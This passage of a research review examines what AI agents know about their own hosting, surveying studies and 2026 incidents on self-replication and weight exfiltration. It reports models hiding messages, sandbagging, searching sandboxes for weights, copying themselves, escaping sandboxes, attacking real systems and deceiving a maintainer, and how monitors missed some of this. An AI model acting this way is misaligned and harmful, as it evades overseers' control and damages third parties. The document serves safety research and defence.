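In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study from AISI, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues asked which features of a situation lead models to misbehave. They built 11 simulated office settings in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six of the features should matter to a model pursuing a goal. These include a threat of replacement, a conflict between the model's goal and people's goals, and whether someone would review its actions. The other six include the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

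The analysis estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, or a 33% rate to 50%. Giving the model a goal, or setting its goal against people's, had the most predictable effects. When either had a large effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Information about human review, or about whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, had large effects less often and in less consistent directions.

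Human review is the feature closest to knowledge of monitoring, so this is some evidence that a story about conflicting goals influences current models more than facts about their chances of getting caught. The evidence is limited because the researchers had to adjust the settings until models misbehaved at all, and because, as they note, the information on whether an action would work was often subtler than the passages about goals.

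A model may also fail to use a fact stated plainly in its prompt. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4 was told that dismissing a direct message would hide it from the user. It dismissed a message that complained about the model, and wrote that the message would still reach the user. The researchers could not tell whether this was confusion, an inaccurate account of the model's reasons, or an attempt to mislead anyone reading its reasoning.

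In the most relevant transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to review security alerts, one of which reported that a copy of the model had tried and failed to copy out its weights before its planned deletion. Gemini dismissed the alert, which was the misbehaviour the setting was designed to measure. It then searched its sandbox for the weights, which the researchers had not expected. It looked for files named after the model in the story, then for very large files, and found neither. The summary of its reasoning refers to an "experimental environment" whose location it did not know. It then wrote a short statement of its values to a file and looked for a way to send that out instead, but the sandbox had no network tools it could use.

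Gemini was wrong about at least three of the seven kinds of fact. It wrote as if it were Beam 3, the fictional model in the prompt. It also treated a test as real, or at least played along, and searched a sandbox that had never contained its weights. It tried despite these errors, which fits Carlsmith's argument that a model can intend to copy out its weights without knowing where it is. Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour rare and the transcript cherry-picked. They had only summaries of the model's reasoning, so it may have been role-playing. Agents have also been mistaken about their surroundings in real incidents.

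Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted very differently to a similar alert. Its prompt called it "Alex", but it wrote that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. It identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. The study still counted this as misbehaviour because the model had not passed the alert on to a person.

In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to avoid such artificial stories by giving Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. A honeypot here is a task in which a misaligned model could further its own ends by doing something an aligned model would have no reason to do. In one, the model reviews an upgrade to a monitor that looks for scheming in models like itself, and it could find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The model therefore sees real code that bears on how its developer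 monitors models, which is information few outsiders have.

None of the models schemed without special prompting. The researchers' summary, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, also reports results for ten prompts that encouraged situational awareness or the pursuit of goals without giving the model a hidden goal. Two of these prompts, both written to heighten situational awareness, led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Models schemed more when the prompt also gave them a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. The tasks involving the scheming monitor produced the highest rates of scheming across all models and prompts.

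Access to information about monitoring did not by itself make these models misbehave, but when a prompt gave them a motive, they misbehaved most where they could access the monitoring. The honeypots are stronger evidence than most because the tasks were real and the models rarely suspected a test. However, the honeypots cover three models from one company, and a rate of zero in a limited set of tasks cannot rule out rare cases.

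Small changes to the text a model is given can have large effects on its behaviour. The same summary describes a simulated setting in which Gemini models had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing them. The models sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after an automated investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to hide what it knew on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its score from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a line to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment raised the score to about 51%, recovering 83% of the loss.

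### What a direct test would need

A direct test would ask a model about its own hosting, access rights and monitoring, and check its answers against verified facts. Outsiders can verify a model's identity with a method like the one in *Forty Questions*, but to check its answers on those three topics they would need the developer's records from the day of the test, because clusters and permissions change. Testers could instead build a mock company and choose the facts themselves. That would make the answers easy to check and show how well a model finds things out, but not what it already knows about its real developer. Either test should include questions the model has no way to answer, where the correct response is that it doesn't know.

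The score of another company's model, or of an engineer who has read everything the developer has published, is a fairer baseline than random guessing. Suppose a test has 20 questions with four options each and a pass mark of nine. A pure guesser would get five right on average and have only a 4% chance of passing. But a model that knows how data centres usually work might rule out two options on every question, and it would then pass about 75% of the time without knowing anything about its own developer.

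Tests should score confident errors separately, because a model that guesses wrong during a real attempt risks detection. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of a quite different skill, shows how to measure them. It asked six models to match three answers to their authors and subtracted each model's accuracy from its stated confidence. Three of the models did about as well as guessing, averaging between 0.69 and 1.05 correct out of three, but reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%.

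A simpler method gives one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus three for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. A model that answers eight of 20 questions correctly scores 8 if it says "I don't know" to the rest, but −28 if it guesses and gets them all wrong. Testers could set the penalty higher to represent closer monitoring.

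It is difficult to keep a test's answers out of training data if the test is used more than once. Published tests end up in the text that later models learn from, and models may pick up the tests' quirks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a formatting tag common in alignment tests had a small effect on how the most capable models behaved. Testers who use a mock company can generate new names and layouts for every run, but those who use real facts would have to keep the questions, answers and logs private and publish only the scores. The answer key would also describe the developer's systems, so it would need as much protection as the systems themselves.

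A low score could mislead, since a model that recognised the test might hide what it knew. A score well below chance can reveal this. Llama scored 15.6% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it must have known many of the answers to avoid them. A model that aimed for exactly 25% would be much harder to detect.

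## Experiments in which the weights were within reach

Since late 2024, several groups have run replication experiments with agents that could read a model's weights as files. These experiments test what an agent can find and use on a real machine, whereas a questionnaire tests what a model can state about its circumstances. The results are evidence about self-locating knowledge only to the extent that the researchers left something for the agent to find, so it matters what they told the agent at the start and whether the weights it copied were its own.

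### Instructions to replicate

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a second, separate system was running at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the Llama agent in 5 of 10, but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

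The agents had very little to search for. Each one started in the project folder that contained its own parts, including a subfolder named "local_model_weights" and another with scripts for starting the model. In the full log of one successful Qwen run, the agent found the weights with its first command, which listed this folder and showed both subfolders. The same agent then needed about seven rounds to establish that a network port was free, because the usual tools for checking were missing.

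The agents did have to learn what they consisted of, because a working copy needs an inference server as well as a harness. In three of the ten Llama trials, the agent never produced a plan that a person could have followed to make a copy. For example, it failed to see that it had to start the model itself, or it set up a dummy server and treated that as the model. Another agent suspected that two programs were competing for the same port and shut one down. That program was the inference server running the agent, so the trial ended. The agent probably did not recognise the process as its own.

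Pan and colleagues concluded that the agents had enough "self-perception" and situational awareness to replicate. That is fair for this task, which needed only a little of either. An agent could start in its own folder, read a few scripts and learn how its parts fitted together without knowing which model it was. In the counted trials, it did not have to move anything to another machine. The team had earlier seen a copy succeed between two computers on a local network.

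The team's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), added that step. The agent had to set up its copy in a second container, and the prompt supplied the container's address and passkey. The researchers gave no instructions for making the copy, and they left some necessary software off the list of requirements so that the agent would have to notice what was missing. They gave 32 systems ten trials each, and 11 replicated at least once, though some passages of the paper give nine.

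Again, each agent had its own project folder with a labelled directory for the weights. In about 90% of cases, the agents transferred the whole folder with a single command, so they didn't have to work out which files were the weights.

The hard part was getting the copy to run. In one successful trial, an agent built on Mistral-Large-2411 did not know how to start its model server. It guessed, read a script to find out why the guess was wrong, and searched its files until it found the right one. That model and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest success rates, at 70%. Across the 32 systems, success had a correlation of 0.69 with the model's score on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Stronger models were better at recovering from errors, a general skill that requires no special self-knowledge.

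These agents copied the models they were running on, which earlier tests had not asked for. Pan and colleagues note that METR had asked agents to set up GPT-J, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used Mistral 7B, both small, openly available models. Pan and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's o1 because a copied agent would still depend on the company's server and would stop working when the company turned it off.

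The 2025 study also includes a case that the team describes as self-exfiltration without explicit instructions. The researchers gave a Qwen2.5-72B agent a file about a system upgrade that would permanently shut down the old version. They asked it to analyse the file and try to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another server. But this instruction comes close to asking for a copy, and the agent had read about self-replication in the file, which gave the risk of it as the reason for the upgrade. Still, the case shows that an agent can choose to copy itself as a means to a goal when its own files and a second machine are both available.

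### Copies nobody asked for

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, left the idea out of the prompt. They ran agents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines and starts more copies of a program on request. They told the agent in the prompt that it was a service on such a cluster. In the first setting, it had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. In the second, it had to keep its service available while an automatic process removed copies of it. The team tested 21 models ten times in each setting. That total counts three models twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

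In the first setting, 18 of the 21 models added at least one copy in some trials, and 14 sometimes exceeded the three copies the task required. A human operator would normally add copies of an overloaded service, so the researchers treated only the excess as a sign of risk. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in every trial, but Qwen exceeded three every time and Claude never did.

An agent only had to tell Kubernetes how many copies to start, so it did not need to find its weights. Each new copy of an open-weight model included the weights, but for closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o, each copy was only another harness (the agent software and its settings) that sent requests to the same remote model as before. Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as copying a model's weights, code and runtime environment onto other machines, so the closed models did not meet the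 study's own definition.

The agents did have to find out which deployment was their own. One successful agent looked up its container's name and queried the cluster to find which deployment the container belonged to. An agent built on Qwen3-8B skipped this step and chose the first deployment on the list, which the researchers had put there as a distraction. It raised that deployment to five copies and then ten, while its own service remained overloaded. GPT-4o tried to enlarge a deployment that did not exist. When that failed, it created a new one, which did not help the original service.

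These are small examples, but they are the closest the replication experiments come to testing self-location. The agent had several candidates, only one of which was itself. Querying the cluster would have shown which one, but some agents acted without checking. A model searching a company's systems for its own weights could make the same mistake.

The second setting was harder because enlarging a deployment helped only briefly. An agent had to recognize that the whole deployment would disappear, then create a separate one. Fourteen of the 21 agents never did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, did best, succeeding 7 times out of 10. Many agents kept adding copies to the deployment that the automatic process was shrinking, although they could see the number of copies falling.

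When Zhang and colleagues told agents in the first setting not to consume cluster resources, o4-mini added copies in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they also warned it that failure would lead to its shutdown, it added copies in three. They describe this increase as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but the difference is one trial. They also report that the Claude models stopped all replication under the resource rule, but in their results Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in all ten trials.

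### The search step in the Palisade experiment

In a study by Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research, each agent worked on a host machine that held the model's weights. The agent had to gain control of a second machine, the target, and set up a working copy of the model there. The target machines were deliberately easy to break into and had none of the defences that a company would normally add. Once an agent controlled the target, the researchers recorded separately whether it found the weights on the host, copied them across, started a server and got an answer from the new copy.

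For the open-weight Qwen models, the first agent broke into the target and then started a sub-agent to do the copying. Claude and GPT models did both in one session. For each step, the table gives the number of runs that passed out of those that reached it. The last column counts all runs in which the agent did not refuse the task.

| Model | Found the files | Copied the weights | Working copy, all runs |
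|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 15 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 9 | – | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 7 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 of 36 | 8 of 35 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 37 | 32 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 42 of 45 | 20 of 42 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
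| GPT-5.1 | 78 of 77 | 22 of 78 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 34 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The figure for GPT-5.1 is odd because an agent doing both jobs could look for the files on the host before breaking into the target. In one run, it found the files but never broke into the target.

Runs rarely failed because the model couldn't find the files. The three Claude models found them in 107 of 108 runs. Together, the Claude and GPT models found the files in 261 runs, copied the weights in 146 and produced a working copy in 49. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, found the files in almost every run but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, improved almost entirely in moving the files and getting the copy to run.

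For Qwen3.5-122B, Air and colleagues report that the largest drop came when the first agent handed over to the second. The first agent gained full control of the target in 30 runs, but a sub-agent started in only 15 of them and found the files in 12. Of the 18 runs lost between gaining control and finding the files, 15 therefore ended before any sub-agent could look. Qwen3.6-35B had a similar problem, with sub-agents starting in 10 of 25 runs.

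The zero for Qwen3.5-35B is harder to interpret because its nine runs are those in which the first agent gained control of the target, and the study doesn't report how many sub-agents started. The model may have been unable to find the files, or it may never have launched a sub-agent to look for them. For the other Qwen models, the sub-agents that started found the files 46 times out of 52.

After a successful run, the researchers saved the state of the target machine and used it as the host for the next round. The next agent therefore had to find the weights where an earlier agent had put them, rather than in a folder the researchers had laid out. The copies differed in their paths, start-up scripts and settings. Even so, sub-agents using Qwen3.5-122B found the files in 49 of 57 cases (86%) in the second round and 24 of 29 (83%) in the third, about the same as the 80% in the first round.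 An agent that can read the whole disk doesn't seem to need a familiar layout.

Qwen3.6-27B also completed a chain of copies on rented machines in four countries. The researchers started it once, in Canada, and each copy then set up the next, in the United States, Finland and India. The three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The agent copied its own weights each time, but its prompt identified its current machine as their source, and the researchers made each new target appear under the same name.

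### What the prompts gave away

The researchers wrote three versions of the sub-agent's instructions, with differing amounts of information about what to copy. The default version told the sub-agent to use the model weights and settings from its current machine. Another also named the model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The third told the sub-agent to examine its own deployment on that machine and reproduce it elsewhere.

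Comparing the three versions would give the most direct evidence in this experiment on whether prior knowledge matters, but Air and colleagues report only pooled results. The published rates therefore don't show whether an agent that had to discover its own set-up did worse than one that knew the model's name. Even the third version told the agent the most valuable fact, which machine its model was on.

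The Claude and GPT agents got more help. Their prompts presented the task in different ways, such as a security competition or research, but every example prompt in the paper names the Qwen model and states that its weights are on the agent's current machine. The 81% success rate of Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could find and install another model when given a name and location, and provides no evidence that it could find its own weights.

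In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the host, but in some it worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it onto the target. The researchers had not suggested this, and it was most common with Opus 4.6. If a model is published, an agent that knows its name may not need to know where the files are, who has permission to read them or how to get them past a limit on outgoing data.

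An agent that got its own name wrong, as Qwen3.5-Plus often did in Krishna and Jain's tests, would download the wrong model. In the Palisade set-up, the prompt or the files on the host could correct the mistake. A secret model has no public copy to download, so its correct name is only a clue about what to look for.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studies a model that writes the code and training data for a new model instead of copying its own weights, so it never has to know where those weights are. To do everything its parent can, the new model would have to learn everything its parent knows, so the study begins with a model that learns only to repeat the process. For a large model, copying the weights file would be far easier than training a successor this way.

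### Smaller devices and a controller elsewhere

In October 2026 Anthropic published its own replication experiments and warned that small models might soon be able to spread without data centres. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, but models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the process. In one experiment, the researchers ran a small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes.

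Critics objected that the model controlling the experiments ran elsewhere. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises their view that the tests were simplified and did not show self-replication. The objection matters here for the same reason as with Opus 4.6 and Qwen. If one model makes the decisions and another arrives on the new device, the controller has shown only that it can install software. Such a test can still help show how easily people could spread a small model on purpose, or how a strong agent might deploy weaker helpers.

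### The trend in component tests

Most of these experiments are single studies with their own rules, so their results are hard to compare over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers a longer period. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the institute's replication evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. That appears to be the most recent public figure for these tasks, and it predates every model released in 2026.

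The tasks come from *RepliBench*, a suite of 20 task families in four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, exfiltrating weights, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The five leading models first tested could exfiltrate weights under simple security arrangements but struggled with identity checks and with making a copy last. By the third quarter of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute still found the best models strongest at obtaining resources and weaker at setting up a copy and maintaining access to the machine.

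An average of 60% over separate tasks is not a 60% chance of replicating. An agent would have to complete the stages in sequence, without being noticed. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

of attempts. Real stages would be harder than the simplified versions, but an agent could also retry some of them, so the true figure might be higher or lower. The UK AI Security Institute draws a cautious conclusion from the tests. A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

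The published rise from 5% to 60% combines the four areas, so it does not measure a rise in self-knowledge. A model can get better at renting servers without learning anything about its own hosting. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, although other researchers have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus took an opportunity to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after being trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%. Information about its situation made the model much more willing to act, but the test provided the opportunity.

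### From an open folder to a guarded server

A closed model would have to begin several steps earlier than any of these agents. In the Palisade experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.6 which model to copy and which machine had its files. The agent could already read those files and had a working configuration to imitate. The researchers also identified a target in the prompt and said that it had GPUs. The experiment supplied most of the seven kinds of fact that a model might need, and monitoring was irrelevant because nobody was trying to stop the agent.

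It helps to split the chance of success into two parts:

P(working copy) = P(reaches readable weights) × P(working copy, given readable weights).

The Palisade results estimate only the second part. Among the runs in which the agent had found the files, Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 35, or about 6%, and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 35, or about 83%. If a closed model had a 1% chance of reaching its weights on a guarded server, its overall chance would have risen more than fourteenfold in nine months, from about 0.06% to 0.8%, with no change in what it knew about its developer. Even a perfect score on the second part would now raise the total only to 1%. A larger increase would have to come from the first part, which none of these experiments measured.

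The 83% is probably too high for a frontier model copying itself. Frontier weights are much larger than the Qwen files and may need special serving software and many more GPUs. Air and colleagues acknowledge this barrier and think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding a machine to receive the copy, since few servers on the internet have the right GPUs and are open to attack. Their agents did not have to look for such a server. Both problems are likely to shrink as models become more capable and hardware spreads.

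The results apply more directly to research projects inside a company that put weights on the machine where an agent runs its code. The developer should assume that the agent will find them, because even the weaker agents usually did and Claude models almost never failed. Renaming the folder or moving the files to an unusual path would add very little protection. It is less certain that an agent could tell its own weights from other models', since neither the Fudan papers nor Air and colleagues describe a test with both present. Some of the Kubernetes agents enlarged the wrong deployment, which suggests that some agents would also choose the wrong weights.

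An experiment on the missing part would put the agent's weights on a separate machine, near other models' weights, without telling the agent which were its own. It would also count the wrong places the agent tried, since each would give a real defender a chance to notice. A simpler first step is already possible because Palisade has published the records of its runs. Anyone could sort them by the three versions of the instructions and see whether the agents that had to examine their own deployment found the files less often than those that knew the model's name.

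## Incidents of 2026: what agents outside their test environments knew

In the replication experiments, agents could already read the weights, and the researchers told them most of what they needed to know. In several incidents in 2026, agents got from a test environment into real systems that nobody had described to them, while the weights they ran on were somewhere else. These incidents are evidence about how well an agent can work out where it is from what it finds, which the experiments did not test.

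Investigators can establish what an agent did more easily than what it believed. They relied on the reasoning the models wrote before each action, the models' answers to questions inserted partway through a transcript, and replays, in which they changed a detail and ran the model again from that point. These methods sometimes give conflicting results.

Claude Mythos Preview is the simplest case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in April, describes some reckless actions by early internal versions. In one test, the model was told to try to get out of a sandbox, and it got out and reached the internet. The model knew from its instructions that it was in a sandbox. The sandbox was separate from the system running the model, so leaving it did not bring the weights within reach. In the later incidents, nobody had asked the agents to go where they went.

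### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. OpenAI attributes most of what followed to a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

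Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service for installing software. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

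The agents knew which test they were in but were wrong about how OpenAI would score it. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the whole effort did not improve their scores.

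The agents had relied on public information that did not match the particular system they were in. A model that had read how AI companies generally store weights could likewise be wrong about how its own developer stores them.

The agents' other guesses about their surroundings were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also host the machines used in the test. The agents it sent to look for a connection found none, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why any agent had thought there might be one. Some agents correctly concluded that the logs inside their own container were not the authoritative record of what they had done. Others seemed to assume that a scorer would not look at their reasoning ("Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?", one wrote). OpenAI was not running its monitors for written reasoning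 on these tests, but the reasoning was recorded, and the investigators later read it.

Despite these errors, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines, according to OpenAI. They went from a single server to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they took administrator control of a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. They obtained tokens for several internal services, including the ones that store cloud secrets and manage identities and access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found key material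 that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential.

### What the agents could find out, and at what cost

OpenAI unintentionally tested how much the agents depended on what they already knew. On 6 July, after an outage, it rebuilt the software service, which erased the agents' messages and closed some of the routes they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had new message boards by that evening, so losing their notes had delayed them by about a day.

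The agents may have started with some knowledge, though. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were already using the service to communicate and reach the internet. In one of the training runs that produced the model, OpenAI found that agents probed their environment more as training went on and sometimes earned rewards for it. A model trained on its developer's machines can therefore learn habits that work on those machines and that it could not learn from public text. OpenAI has not said whether this model also learnt specific facts, such as the names or layout of internal systems.

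Working as a group made each wrong guess less damaging. In the earlier calculation with six facts, a single model bore the whole risk of each guess. Here, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and the others learnt from the results. Discoveries also remained available after the agents that made them were gone, as the reused key material shows. A group like this can keep going after far more mistakes than a single agent can, provided that the mistakes don't lead the developer to shut down the whole group.

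The mistakes left traces, and OpenAI's staff saw some of them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The outage on 4 July led to the rebuild, but the people in charge of the response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after a third alert, about unusual requests involving identities, on 19 July, three weeks after the first. The company says that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

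### Models told that they were offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

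The three models formed different pictures of where they were:

- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package on a real public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut it down automatically. The model then spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was a sealed replica. It broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other contestants' targets, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
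- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It knew that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. Four separate runs made the same mistake about the same company.

Anthropic first said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

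Anthropic based the new view on several methods, including replays, a closer reading of the models' reasoning and an analysis of their internal states. In one test, it showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each result from the incident transcript on its own and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. They labelled 79% of the results as real, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real about 1% of the time. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, although that comparison covers only the stretch in which it was debating whether the system was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that the environment accidentally misled the model and that the model defended this false premise against contrary evidence.

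The gap also matters for benchmarks such as *EvalDetectBench*, which ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Mythos 5 could usually recognise a real system when that was the only question it was given, but it rarely did so while working on a task. Scores from direct questions may therefore overstate how well an agent will understand its situation while it works.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

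Anthropic's July report was based on a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It then broke into another organisation's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

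Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

This is good evidence that there were few other incidents of the same kind, but weaker evidence that few agents looked for weights. The first scan selected for contact with the internet, so it might have missed an agent that looked for weights on an internal network without using a public address. An agent's reasoning could also have misled the reviewer. When Anthropic ran one of its other monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it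 to classify them as harmless. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### A test with the internet left on

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access in its July test, with filters against cyber misuse turned off. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, AISI counted 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions.

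In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI told Out-Law that it had not previously seen such severe, unprompted deception aimed at a real person. It knows of no resulting harm.

As in the other incidents, the agents were stuck. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had not explicitly forbidden deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Unlike Anthropic's models, these agents had not been told that they were offline, so they had much less reason to take the internet for a simulation.

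AISI later replayed the scenario to test whether a mistaken belief had still contributed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When AISI asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

### Which corrections changed what the models did

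Anthropic replayed its own incidents to test the same question. The table shows how often each model went ahead, with and without a change to its input.

| Model | Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Forceful note from the user's side prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
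| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the host was real and on the public internet | about 45% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |

The false belief that mattered for Opus 4.7 was that it had permission. It already knew the company was real, so further proof of that made no difference, but a notice denying access cut the rate by two-thirds. In most of the remaining cases, the model only read material, which could include real users' data.

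The internal research model seemed to take into account whether its target was real, but it rarely had enough evidence to tell. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays that started where it had originally recognised the company, so its stopping in the incident itself was partly luck. When Anthropic wrote the correct conclusion into the model's reasoning, it always stopped.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. More signs of reality made it more likely to say that the internet might be real, but did not change what it did. Telling it plainly that the internet was real stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. In AISI's replays, however, clear information that the target was a real person did not reduce its attacks.

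The set-ups may explain the difference, though the two groups also measured different actions. Anthropic's statement removed the excuse that the model's reasoning depended on, whereas in AISI's test the internet was openly available and there was less of an excuse to remove. Anthropic's incidents involved a false belief, perhaps a convenient one, but Mythos 5 evidently did not need it to attack.

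Even correct information could lose its effect quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

Newer models did better in simulated versions of these situations. Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its sandbox in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, the two newer models did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer two did so only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising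 tests.

These results suggest that poor knowledge of its surroundings would limit a model's success in finding its own weights more than it would deter the model from trying. Agents acted for hours or days on badly mistaken beliefs about the world. Opus 4.7's mistake, matching a target by name without checking further, is the most relevant because a developer's storage may hold many checkpoints with similar names.

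### How far the agents were from their weights

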